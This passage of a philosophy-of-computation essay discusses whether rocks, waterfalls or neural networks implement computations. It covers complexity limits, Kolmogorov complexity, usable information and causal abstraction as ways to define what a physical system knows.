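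Suppose we put the same 256 bits into the waterfall, perhaps as pebbles along its edge. The water's flow doesn't depend on the rules of chess, so no small table is likely to translate the final state into a good move. We could use a table with an entry for every position, but chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and someone would have to work out a move for each. We could also recover the position from the water, but then we would have to work out the move ourselves.

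Aaronson conjectures that any chess-playing procedure that consults a waterfall can be replaced by an equally good one that doesn't, using similar amounts of time and memory. The laptop can't be removed this way, because the translation tables can't play chess without it. This difference doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the water. The conjecture is unproven, and proving it would require details about the physics of waterfalls, but it is hard to see how the water could help.

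This test also distinguishes Flint's image recorder from the computer that builds a model of human psychology. Someone reading the recorder's disk would have to build the model from the images to find out what it would predict, which is about as much work as if they had got the images elsewhere, whereas someone reading the other computer's memory could look up the answer. The device whose strings double in length fails in the same way as the recorder, because working out a long string's label amounts to running the automaton.

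Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that a list of whole numbers could replace Putnam's rock, since we can match step N of any finite computation to the number N. But somebody has to perform that computation elsewhere to know what each number stands for. He also argues that a mapping for every Turing machine would require solving the halting problem (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which is provably impossible. That doesn't follow, since we can label each number as we reach it without knowing whether the machine will stop.

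One reader objected that the mapping doesn't affect the popcorn or even have to exist, so if the right activity is enough for consciousness, the popcorn should be conscious whether or not anyone has worked out a mapping. Manheim replied that the computation took place wherever someone built the mapping. The objection is somewhat persuasive for consciousness, since a system's experience presumably doesn't depend on how hard the system is for others to interpret. It is less persuasive for knowledge as Flint understands it, because he wanted information to be accessible enough to guide action.

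### How cheap is cheap enough?

The test needs a limit on how much work a mapping may do. Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They compare problems using reductions, which translate one problem into another. A reduction that may take polynomial time can solve the original problem itself, so the translation shows nothing about how the two problems are related. Complexity theorists therefore restrict reductions to weaker machines, often ones whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that an equivalence between playing chess and simulating a waterfall is informative only if a machine too weak to do either could carry out the translation.

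The verdict then depends on which weaker machine we choose. Suppose pressing a button switches a lamp between on and off, and a paper strip records each second whether anyone pressed the button. If we group the possible strips by whether they show an odd or even number of presses, the strip implements the lamp's automaton. A machine with logarithmic memory can sort the strips this way, since it only has to remember one bit and its place on the strip. It can also follow any other automaton with a fixed number of states, so limiting the machine to logarithmic memory still lets the strip implement all of them.

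A stricter limit would allow only circuits with a fixed number of layers of logic gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't distinguish odd from even on long strips unless the number of gates grows faster than any fixed power of the strip's length. So if the number of gates is also capped at a fixed power of the length, the strip no longer implements the lamp.

These results describe what happens as inputs grow, but a rock or a disk has only one size. Perfect play on an n × n chessboard provably takes exponential time. Aaronson estimates that it takes about 10⁶⁰ steps on the ordinary board, but that number is fixed, so it is negligible in a theory of growth rates. He replies that such absurd constants are rare enough for growth rates to be a good guide until someone shows otherwise. For a particular object, though, we would still have to state a limit in steps or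 seconds.

The choice of initial encoding matters too. If numbers were given as lists of their prime factors, factoring them would take no work. Aaronson thinks that naming a problem always commits us to a reasonable encoding, and that an encoding of the water that required solving chess problems would change the problem. People who study waterfalls have standard ways to describe them. In Flint's shipping container, nobody specifies an encoding, so we would have to start from some standard physical description, such as the positions of the particles.

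Even with a code and a budget, the test gives results that vary by degree. A third computer might have found the outlines of people in its images without inferring anything about what they want. It would save a reader some of the work of building the psychological model, but less than a finished model would. Complexity theory provides a way to measure the saving, but no basis for saying that knowledge begins at a saving of 50% or 90%. Another of Manheim's readers complained that the criterion excludes some interpretations without solving the general problem of interpreting computation objectively, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word.

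John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, treats an abstraction as a summary that discards most of the information about a system but still answers a chosen class of queries. This suggests that we might count only queries that need little information. We could do this by limiting how much of the system we may inspect. For example, if someone tosses a coin each second to decide whether to press the button, a person who has read all but one second of the strip can only guess whether the lamp is on, but a person who glances at the lamp can tell. Limiting the size of the answer instead would not help, since a chess move fits into twelve bits however hard it is to find.

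The limit on inspection still doesn't rule out stray light, because reading the position of one displaced electron takes few bits. Wentworth is particularly interested in queries about things far away, where noise has erased most of the detail. Restricting queries to these would exclude the electron but not the recorder, whose images could be on another continent within a minute. The amount of information a query needs is therefore another useful measure of effort, but it doesn't supply the missing cut-off.

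### Short descriptions

We could also judge a mapping by the length of its description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a message is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which takes hardly more bits to specify than the number 1,000,000. A million random bits would almost certainly need a program about a million bits long.

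Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks rival interpretations of the same system by their Kolmogorov complexity and counts the one with lower complexity as better. He defines an interpretation as a function from physical states to the states of an abstract machine, together with a function from the machine's inputs to interventions in the system. An interpretation must also satisfy counterfactuals, much as Chalmers required.

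Putnam's mapping scores badly because it needs a record of the rock's path, which gets longer every minute. A description of a laptop's memory cells and voltage ranges stays the same length however long the laptop runs. But Chalmers's clock and dial also score well when the automaton is small, since three short rules are enough to label every state for division by 6.

Mappings for real computers can look contrived by this standard. David Joslin argued in 2006 that common design features such as virtual memory make these mappings very complex. Millhouse replies in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that these cases may even support simplicity criteria. One reason to agree is that a computer with virtual memory keeps a table of where each value is, so a short mapping can refer to the table.

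A more serious problem is that a short mapping can do a lot of computation. Some chess programs take up less than a thousand bytes. A mapping that recovers a position from a record and runs one of these programs is barely longer than the program, and could be much shorter than a description of a laptop's circuits. One of Manheim's readers suggested dividing the complexity of a mind's activity, given a record of swirling sand, by its complexity without the record. A ratio near zero would suggest that the sand was emulating the mind. But with Flint's recorder, the ratio could be near zero for any short program with a long and varied run, because the images and the program together determine every step.

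Counting running time as well as length would heavily penalize a mapping that computes perfect chess only if we counted the steps themselves. A measure that Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s instead adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so the 10⁶⁰ steps of perfect chess would add only about 200 bits.

Length also depends on the language of the description. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Aaronson's version means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. In a language with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", but no words for green and blue, "all emeralds are green" takes longer to state than "all emeralds are grue". A language with a single word for Putnam's state a would make his mapping short in the same way. Aaronson treats vocabulary as a fixed overhead, which he distinguishes from the way description length grows as problems get larger.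 This distinction helps with families of ever-larger systems, but not with a single rock, where the overhead could determine which mapping has the shorter description.

There is still a good reason to prefer short mappings, which comes from a theorem of Leslie Valiant's that Aaronson explains. Let |H| be the number of mappings we are willing to consider. We test them on

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

randomly chosen trials. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any mapping that has predicted every trial correctly will be right in at least a fraction 1 − ε of future trials of the same kind. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ mappings that are 1,000 bits long. To be 99.9% sure that a successful one is wrong at most 1% of the time, we need about 70,000 trials. For mappings a trillion bits long, we would need about 70 trillion.

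So the acceptable length depends on how much testing we can do, which is less arbitrary than choosing a number of bits. But the theorem only establishes when we can trust a mapping's predictions, and a mapping that contains a chess program could pass every trial.

### Equal information

The central condition in Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation* is physical-computational equivalence. Their *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises it as the requirement that a system's physical states carry the same information about the evolving computation as the computational states they stand for, "neither more nor less".

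This could exclude, for example, the paper strip that recorded a ticket dispenser's inputs. Suppose the dispenser starts at "nothing paid" and then receives two inputs, each equally likely to be a coin or a press of the refund button. The strip shows exactly which states the dispenser has passed through, which is 1.5 bits of information. The dispenser's present state carries only about 0.81 bits about that history, because several routes lead to "nothing paid". The strip therefore carries too much information to implement the dispenser. Putnam's rock fails for a similar reason, because its region s5 reveals that this is the fifth minute, while state A reveals only that the minute is odd.

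As Kersten explains, the book calls a description weak if the physical states and transitions match the computational ones, robust if it also meets the equivalence condition, and strong if, in addition, an agent can use the system to compute. Anderson and Piccinini classify a Chalmers-style construction for finite automata as weak at best. They require a robust mapping for genuine implementation and conclude that many systems compute nothing. Since robustness doesn't require a user, Flint could apply the robust standard without first finding an agent in the container.

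The equivalence condition depends on which physical details we include. When a laptop erases a bit, it releases heat, and the exact motion of the atoms in its case still depends on the bit's old value. If the physical state includes those atoms, the laptop carries too much information as well. We can avoid this by including only the charges in the memory cells, which retain hardly any trace of earlier values because digital circuits restore their signals. We can't leave out any part of a strip that records presses of the lamp's button, since whether the lamp is on depends on every second of the strip. This difference is real, but it appears only after someone has decided which parts of the laptop to include.

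Under the condition, Shagrir's three-level gate also seems to count as neither an AND gate nor an OR gate, only as a gate with three values. When only a high voltage counts as 1, low and medium outputs both stand for 0. But a low output occurs only when both inputs are 0, while a medium output can occur whether or not one of them is 1. The physical output therefore carries more information about the computation than the 0 does. An engineer who had built a working adder from such gates might find this result hard to accept.

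Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, praises the book's detail but objects that the unified account it promises relies on a separate mechanistic theory for biological computation. Kersten wonders whether the new account makes that mechanistic theory obsolete, and wanted more on how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models.

### Natural and interchangeable states

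Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 version of the triviality argument shows why one might want to restrict directly how states are grouped. His example, as Schiller describes it in *The Swapping Constraint*, starts with a vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a Coke for 15 cents. The machine needs three states, for 0, 5 or 10 cents paid. Godfrey-Smith replaces it with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped in leaves the water in a new state and makes a unique ripple. A designer who knew enough about the water could build a sensor that sorted the ripples into "do nothing", "release a Coke" and "release a Coke and 5 cents change". The bucket and sensor would then sell drinks correctly.

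Godfrey-Smith concluded that we need some constraint on which physical states can stand for the same formal state. According to Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Godfrey-Smith, Scheutz and Copeland all recommend natural states over gerrymandered ones, and Chalmers later tentatively agreed that this was attractive. The constraint excludes the bucket and Putnam's rock, because the states grouped together in each have no obvious physical property in common. But it raises the same problem as "grue", which is how to say what makes a property natural. Aaronson suspects that the answer depends more on the world than on our concepts, and that analysing language therefore won't provide it.

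Naturalness is also a poor guide to knowledge. If a spy's laptop stores an encrypted report, the charge patterns that mean "the bridge is open" may have nothing physically in common, since they change with every key. The spy can still act on the report because he has the key. The position of an electron displaced by stray light is as natural a property as any in physics, but it isn't knowledge.

Schiller tries to make physical similarity testable. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing the system's overall behaviour or adjusting its sensors. In an ordinary vending machine, the slightly different physical states that all mean "10 cents paid" are interchangeable. Schiller argues that swapping states in the bucket would produce new ripples, and that someone would have to rebuild the sensor to sort them.

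A reviewer suggested to Schiller that any two states that already behave alike would pass this test automatically. The worry seems right if a state includes everything about the water. Suppose the designer has prepared the sensor for every sequence of up to three coins, which gives 15 states of the water. One state follows a single 10-cent coin and another follows two 5-cent coins. If we replace the first state with the second, the next coin produces a ripple that is on the sensor's list. But after one more coin, the water has received the equivalent of four coins, and the list covers only three.

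The swapping test rules out the bucket because its list is finite, but it would not rule out an input memory, whose labels cover every possible record. In the strip for the lamp, for example, "press, press" and "no press, no press" both mean "off", and swapping them makes no difference to whether the lamp is on after the next second. Flint's condition for a layer already guarantees this.

Schiller applies the constraint only within a single system. A computer made of silicon and one made of tin cans and string might run the same program, but no one could exchange their parts. Even within one brain, an old cell might not fit in a young one's place. Schiller suggests that ageing may change which computations a brain performs.

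### Function and content

Piccinini's earlier account, from 2015, starts with a system's purpose. *Review of Physical Computation* quotes his definition of a computing system as a mechanism "whose teleological function is performing a physical computation". A teleological function is a purpose that a thing has through design or evolution, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. The mechanism must also manipulate "medium-independent" vehicles according to a rule. These vehicles are states that could be voltages, levers or anything else with the right differences between them. A rock has no such function, so it computes nothing, even if its states can be mapped onto a computation.

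For machines that people build, function also settles which mapping to use. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) observes that engineers choose the decoding map, so they know how the machine's behaviour relates to the computation before it starts. Nobody has such a map for a brain or an unknown object in a shipping container, so we would have to infer its function from its history, and Flint would have to explain purposes without presupposing agents. Requiring a function could also exclude the knowledge that worried him most, such as a robot vacuum's model of human psychology, if its designers never meant it to have one. A defender could say that training gave the model a function by rewarding it, but a model that arose as an accidental by-product would still not count.

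Medium-independence may not exclude much. Miłkowski, who thinks an account of computation should include mechanisms, remarks in *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* that medium-independent properties exist at every scale and that he remains unconvinced they have a special role.

The semantic view, which Shagrir and Sprevak defend, says that physical states must represent something before they can belong to a computation. This excludes the rock, whose states don't represent anything. It also determines what the three-level gate computes. If the rest of the machine uses a high voltage to represent "true" and both other levels to represent "false", the gate computes AND. Rescorla gives an example in which content matters even though the physics is identical. Two identical calculators are given "115" and "20", and both display "15". One is used in a society that writes numbers in base ten, where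 15 is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 20. The other is used in a society that writes them in base thirteen, where the same symbols mean 187, 26 and 18. The correct remainder there is 5, so only the first calculator computes remainders.

A definition of knowledge can't easily use this view. Flint wanted to find a computation in an object and then ask what its states represent in the world. If we have to know what the states represent before we can find the computation, the search for a computation adds nothing. A theory of representation that doesn't depend on computation or knowledge, perhaps one based on causes and evolutionary history, could avoid this circularity. But then that theory would distinguish knowledge from the imprints of stray light, and we could apply it to the object without looking for a computation.

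Rescorla rejects the semantic view as a general account. An elevator controller can follow its program without its states meaning anything, though a program for calculating remainders requires states that represent numbers. On his own view, a system implements a model if and only if the model accurately describes it, including what it would do in other circumstances. A model of an elevator includes doors, floors and buttons, so Searle's wall doesn't implement it, however we group the wall's molecules.

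This rules out the rock as an implementation of any model whose states have a specific physical or representational meaning. For models that define their states only by how they lead to one another, such as Putnam's A and B, Rescorla relies on the same constraints as everyone else, and he says that neither he nor anyone else has settled every worry about triviality. He also declines to reduce implementation to anything more basic. Scientists use concepts such as force, virus and interest rate without reductive definitions, and he sees no reason to treat implementation differently. He thinks knowledge resists reduction too. If he is right, Flint's project of defining knowledge in purely physical terms may be impossible, though partial tests for knowledge could still be useful.

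### Accepting that everything computes

Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain runs. He rejects only what Chalmers calls the computational sufficiency thesis, the assumption that implementing the right program is enough for a mind. Without that assumption, the bucket doesn't undermine cognitive science, just as it doesn't undermine electrical engineering. A scientist explaining how people speak starts with their speech, then looks for a mapping that follows the causes inside the brain and predicts both new sentences and new brain states. She has no reason to look for such a mapping in the bucket, because it produces no speech to explain.

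Flint's definition contains a similar sufficiency thesis, because it treats a layer with mutual information as enough for knowledge. We could follow Schweizer and drop it. Knowledge would then require a mapping that explains something the system does. This would exclude the rock, but also the map that sank with its ship before anyone used it. Cases like that made Flint abandon his definition in terms of action. We could include the map by counting what the crew would have done with it, but the definition would then depend on agents again.

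Curtis-Trudel agrees that contrived mappings are harmless, and he takes his reason from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands us a pile of playing cards and asks for "the number", we can't answer until we know whether to count cards or packs. The number is 52 under the concept "card" and 1 under the concept "pack", but nobody concludes that counting is trivial. In computation, a labelling scheme plays the role of the concept. It groups physical states and assigns a mathematical value to each group. Shagrir's three-level gate, for instance, computes AND under one scheme and OR under another.

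Once we fix the scheme, the claim that a circuit computes AND can be false. Engineers have good reasons, such as reliability, to choose some schemes over others, and neuroscientists can look for schemes that fit what they know about neurons. Curtis-Trudel doubts that there is an informative general rule for choosing, and he doesn't claim that the useful schemes are privileged in any deeper sense. He thinks we have no reason to prefer one of Putnam's schemes for the rock to another, and that this shows only that computation is not a fruitful way to understand rocks.

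Suppose someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in Flint's shipping container. They could write down a labelling scheme before the next run, and the run might prove them wrong. Someone else could write down a different scheme for the same region and find much less knowledge there. If both sets of predictions succeeded, Curtis-Trudel's account would give us no reason to call either person mistaken, just as it isn't a mistake to count packs when someone else has counted cards.

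## If groupings are unconstrained, does everything know everything?

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in Lisbon while a rock lies on a hillside in Norway, and nothing passes between them. On the simple mapping account, we could read the rock as running almost any program. But no grouping of the rock's states would give it any information about how the coin landed.

Let C be the result of the toss and R the rock's low-level configuration. If we sort the rock's configurations into two equally likely groups, "heads" and "tails", the group and the coin can combine in four ways, each with probability ¼. The pair has an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Uneven groups do no better. If the "heads" group has a probability of 0.9, the group's entropy is 0.47 bits and the pair's is 1.47, which again leaves zero. The data-processing inequality covers every possible grouping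 g:

I(g(R);C) ≤ I(R;C) = 0.

A rock passes through so many states that, if we can group them freely, we can match them to the steps of almost any computation. But merging states can't add information about the outside world, so no grouping carries more of it than the finest one, which keeps every state separate.

### Choosing the decoder after the toss

Someone could still make the rock seem to know the result by looking at the coin first. After heads, they put the rock's present configuration in the "heads" group, and after tails they put it in the "tails" group. The label then matches the coin every time, but only because the rule for labelling the rock depends on the coin. If K is the choice of rule, then

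I(R,K;C) = I(R;C) + I(K;C|R) = 0 + 1.

The whole bit of information comes from the choice of rule. Putnam's method also fits the labels to a single run, which the simple mapping account allows. Mutual information is calculated across many runs, so the same rule must be used in all of them.

Searching through many groupings can have the same effect as looking at the coin. Suppose we record the rock's state during 20 tosses and then test about a million unrelated groupings. Each has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of matching all 20 results, so we would expect about one to match. That grouping would still have only an even chance of matching the next toss.

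This limit applies only to facts that have left no trace on the object. If light from the coin reaches the rock, the rock's atoms may carry information about the toss, and how much they carry depends on what else we know about them. Suppose the light flips one atom between states 0 and 1 if the coin shows heads, and doesn't change it if the coin shows tails. If the atom was equally likely to start in either state, its final state has no mutual information with the coin. If it had a 90% chance of starting at 0, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

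### Messages and keys

The one-time pad, a method of encryption, works the same way as the atom. It combines each bit of a message with a random key bit to produce a ciphertext bit, which is 0 if the message and key bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

| Message | Key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both messages are equally likely, each row has probability ¼. A ciphertext of 0 is as likely to come from message 0 as from message 1, so the ciphertext alone contains zero bits of information about the message. So does the key alone. Together they determine the message, so a slip of paper with both written on it contains the full bit.

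We could choose a decoder that turns the ciphertext into the right message, but we would have to build the key into it. If the pad shifts each letter of a five-letter word by a random amount, different keys would turn the same ciphertext into any of the 11,881,376 strings of five letters, including HELLO and LATER. Whoever picks the decoder that produces HELLO has supplied the information.

A one-time pad needs a key as long as the message. Most ciphers use much shorter keys, and then the ciphertext alone may determine the message. For example, a cipher that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet has only 26 keys, and for a long English text only one of them is likely to give readable words. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. These have high mutual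 information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. With a cipher like this, a free choice of decoder does reveal something that was in the ciphertext, but the decoder performs all the computation needed to break the cipher.

### Facts that follow from what is stored

The same thing happens with arithmetic. Suppose someone picks two different prime numbers below 100 at random and writes only their product on a slip of paper. There are 25 such primes and 300 possible pairs, so the choice has an entropy of about 8.23 bits. Every number has only one set of prime factors, so the slip contains all 8.23 bits about the pair. For example, if the product is 8633, the primes must be 89 and 97. A reader who tried each prime in turn would need 24 divisions to find them. If we let a decoder do those divisions and credit the slip with the answer, the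 slip "knows" how to factor 8633.

This calculation depends on choosing the primes at random. Whether 8633 is prime isn't a matter of chance, so the answer has no entropy and nothing can have mutual information with it. By this measure, the slip and a mathematician who has just factored 8633 both have zero knowledge of whether it is prime.

Logical omniscience is a related problem in philosophy and computer science. On a common formal account, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its information, so it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* points out that this account poorly suits computer security, where we may want to reason about an adversary who can't factor a large number. One of the four remedies it examines, algorithmic knowledge, credits an agent only with what its own algorithm can work out.

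In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but couldn't quickly give the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer means knowing how to answer a whole family of similar questions in a reasonable time. A person can have a fast method for multiplying without a fast method for factoring.

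This proposal requires us to choose the family of questions. Whether 432,150 has smaller factors is a hard question if we treat it as one about large numbers in general, but an easy one if we treat it as one about numbers that end in 0. Aaronson thinks that to know the answer, a person must know a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it. He doubts that complexity theory has come close to a satisfying account of knowledge, but his proposal explains why it is wrong to credit the slip with knowledge, since the slip has no method for answering anything.

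*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger example. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess without studying human games, using only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which have short descriptions. Standard information theory implies that it learned little or nothing, since everything in the trained network follows from a short program. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion is clearly wrong.

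So even with a free choice of decoder, an object knows only what its state determines, together with any background facts we hold fixed. A definition of knowledge that allows this is still far too broad. Flint's image recorder would know every conclusion anyone could draw from its images, including a model of human psychology.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace mutual information with a measure that allows only a limited class of decoders, V. A decoder f in this class takes the state x of an object and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y of some fact. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. A decoder that was certain and right has a penalty of zero, and one that gave the truth a probability of ½ has a penalty of 1 bit. The lowest average penalty that any decoder in V can achieve is

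H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V.

Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest average penalty without access to the object. The usable information that X has about Y is the improvement:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The class V must include decoders that ignore the object, so usable information is never negative. If the object and the fact are independent, usable information is zero, so the rock still has no information about the coin in Lisbon. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

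We can apply this to the machine from an earlier example that watches three tosses of a bent coin. The coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. One version of the machine stores all three results, and another stores only its best guess about the coin, based on the majority. A decoder with no access to the memory can do no better than give each type of coin a probability of ½, which costs 1 bit. A decoder that reads one stored toss can be 90% confident, and its average penalty is

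−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The log of tosses therefore has about 0.53 bits of usable information for decoders that read a single memory cell. The stored guess is right 97.2% of the time, which gives 0.82 bits. Decoders that can read more cells get more out of the log:

| Cells a decoder may read | Log of three tosses | Stored best guess |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.53 bits | 0.82 bits |
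| Two | 0.74 bits | 0.82 bits |
| Three | 0.86 bits | 0.82 bits |

Replacing the log with a guess reduces the mutual information from 0.86 to 0.82 bits but increases the information usable by a one-cell decoder from 0.53 to 0.82 bits. The increase is even larger with a one-time pad. If a memory stores a ciphertext bit and a key bit in separate cells, a one-cell decoder gets no information about the message. Once a processor has decrypted the message and stored the result, the same decoder gets the full bit.

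This deals with much of Flint's complaint about the image recorder. A computer that stores a model of human psychology has more usable information about how people will behave than one that stores only images, but only for a decoder that couldn't build such a model itself. The images are at least as good for a decoder that could.

Xu and colleagues also tested the measure on videos of two handwritten digits moving around a screen. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. With an image-predicting neural network as the class of decoders, usable information generally fell as the frames got further apart. The researchers could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. The measure can thus distinguish evidence that is easy to use from evidence that a deterministic process has scrambled, even though neither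 has lost any information.

### The cost of finding a decoder

A decoder may run quickly only because someone did the hard work beforehand. For example, we could make a table of all 300 products of two different primes below 100, with the factors beside each. A decoder that uses this table can look up 8633 and find its factors without doing any division. If V contains this decoder, the slip has 8.23 bits of usable information about the primes.

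Finzi and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, objecting that Xu's measure can limit how long a decoder runs but doesn't count the time needed to find it. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is an example. Xu and colleagues take V to be a class of language-processing functions, and say that decrypting an RSA message increases its usable information from about zero. But for any RSA key, there is a fast decoder with the secret key built in. If V contained every fast decoder, it would contain that one, and the encrypted message would already have as much usable information as the decrypted one. To exclude that decoder, we must limit what may be built into a decoder as well as how long it runs.

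A large class of decoders also makes usable information harder to measure. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating it from a sample. The limit gets looser as the class becomes more flexible and tighter as the sample grows. With too flexible a class and too few trials, we could find a decoder that seemed to recover the results of 20 past coin tosses from a rock. We would discover the mistake by testing the decoder on new tosses.

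Finzi and colleagues propose a single limit on the time needed to find a decoder and run it. Within this limit, they look for the program that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, counting both the program and the details it fails to predict. They call this program's length the data's epiplexity, and treat the unpredicted details as random. In a collection of small computer-generated images, they estimate that more than 99% of the information, such as exact pixel values, is random.

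This helps explain why a disk full of images seems to contain less knowledge than its size suggests. But epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with a given computing budget could learn from the images. A recorder that had stored the images and a computer that had studied them would get the same score, so we still need to determine which of them has learned that structure.

### Whose decoder counts?

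One option is to let an outside observer choose the class of decoders. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this approach to compare neural networks. The analyst's choice limits how complicated a translation between the networks' internal states can be. This works well when the comparison has a stated purpose. Probes apply the same idea to a single network.

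As a definition of what an object knows, it has the odd consequence that the slip with 8633 on it would come to know the factors when someone elsewhere bought a faster computer. An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much the choice of decoder can matter. They trained features of personal data to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural network. The features usually hid it well from that class, but other classes could recover more of it. Someone who wants to prevent discrimination has good reason to assume a powerful decoder, but that choice depends on the person's purpose, and Flint wanted a definition that assumed no observer.

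We could instead use the system's own later processing as the decoder. V is then the set of functions that the rest of the system can compute from the stored state in the time available. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) describes a similar idea in the philosophy of mind, which he calls the procedural view and attributes to Andy Clark, Hugh Clapin and David Kirsh. On this view, a system represents information explicitly if it can easily access that information and use it in various ways. If the betting circuit in the machine that watches the bent coin is wired to only one memory cell, the one-cell row of the table applies because of how the machine was built.

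This option handles several of the earlier cases well. Flint's recording go-kart never reads its hard drive, so the drive holds no information the kart can use. Likewise, no circuit in a computer reads the electrons that stray light has displaced in the computer's case. A spy's laptop may store its reports only in encrypted form, but it can use the information in them if it also stores the key and a program that applies it. None of this depends on how well an outsider can read the system.

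Steiner objects that the procedural view conflates whether information is present with whether the system can access it. Part of the visual system might hold information that affects behaviour although most of the brain can't use it, and on the procedural view the brain wouldn't represent that information explicitly. He also objects that the view doesn't distinguish information in use from information the system could use later. These are serious objections to a theory of how brains store information, but they matter less for Flint's question, and Steiner allows that accessibility might be relevant to what a system explicitly knows. We can also drop the requirement that information be available for various uses, and count information that only one part of the system reads.

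Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, set a stricter test. They count a system's information about its environment only if the system needs it to keep existing. To measure this, they compare what normally happens to the system with what would happen if someone scrambled its correlations with the environment. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year. Moving hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean makes little difference to how many last another hour. But birds that remember where they hid food would be more likely to die if moved to an unfamiliar forest, so their memories count.

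This test resembles Flint's go-kart experiment, in which he swaps one turn for another, but it requires no outside judgement about how well the system performs. It also excludes most traces of stray light, because a rock's survival doesn't depend on them. However, a robot vacuum's model of its owners might make no difference to how long the vacuum lasts. The test would then miss the knowledge that worried Flint. A measure based on the vacuum's own processing would count that knowledge if some part of the vacuum could read the model.

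### Where does the system end?

We must decide what belongs to a system before we can identify its own processing. Suppose a disk holds one bit of ciphertext from a one-time pad, and its owner carries the key on a memory stick. If the system is only the disk, it has no information about the message. If the system is the disk and the stick, it has one bit of information about the message, but nothing in the system can use it. If the system also includes a computer that can read both and decrypt the message, the bit becomes usable, although the disk is the same in all three cases.

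Steiner connects the procedural view to Clark and Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, on which a notebook or other device that a person relies on can be part of that person's mind. The map on Flint's sinking ship raises the same question of what to count as part of the system. Nothing in the map itself can read it, but the crew can. A reader of Flint's series suggested that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to read maps, and that we would have to model the surroundings to identify possible readers. If we count the crew as part of the system, the map has usable information from the moment they draw it until the ship sinks, even if nobody acts on it. This avoids the problem that made Flint's definition in terms of action fail.

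We also have to limit the system in time. A robot vacuum might store images today and receive a software update tomorrow that uses them to build a model of its owners. The images already count as usable information about human psychology if we include processing done after the update, but not if we include only the software installed now. An owner worried about privacy might care about both answers, but they describe different risks.

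Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on the timescale, the initial probabilities and how we divide the system from its environment. They discuss choosing all three to maximise meaningful information, which might pick out agents automatically. This would not work for usable information. Adding a processor gives the system more decoders, and usable information can't decrease as long as the original decoders could make the best possible guess without looking at the data. To maximise it, we would keep enlarging the system until it included every computer that could read the disk.

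Someone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in part of Flint's shipping container should therefore say which region stores the information, which region reads it, and how long the reading may take. We can describe all three in physical terms without assuming that the container holds an agent, even though Flint hoped to avoid assumptions about where a knower stops and its surroundings begin. Experiments can then show whether the claim is true.

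## Can any neural network be read as running any algorithm?

Neural networks suit such experiments better than rocks or brains do, because researchers can record every activation and change any of them. This lets them test whether a network solves a problem by following a particular algorithm. The usual standard is causal abstraction, a match between a network and a simpler algorithm that holds both when they run normally and when someone interferes with them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents it as a more exact version of Chalmers's requirement that a system's parts affect one another as an automaton's components do. But a theorem from the same year shows that this standard also has a triviality problem unless we limit how we pick out a network's parts.

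### An algorithm and a network that match

Psychologists have long used a test of abstract reasoning in which a child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds match two smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same. A diamond and a square match a smiling face and a frowning one because the objects within each pair differ. Humans and chimpanzees have passed the test, but pigeons have not.

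Geiger and colleagues write the obvious algorithm for this test as a circuit. Its four inputs, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. Every gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate B₁ compares A₁ with A₂, gate B₂ compares A₃ with A₄, and gate C compares B₁ with B₂ to give the answer.

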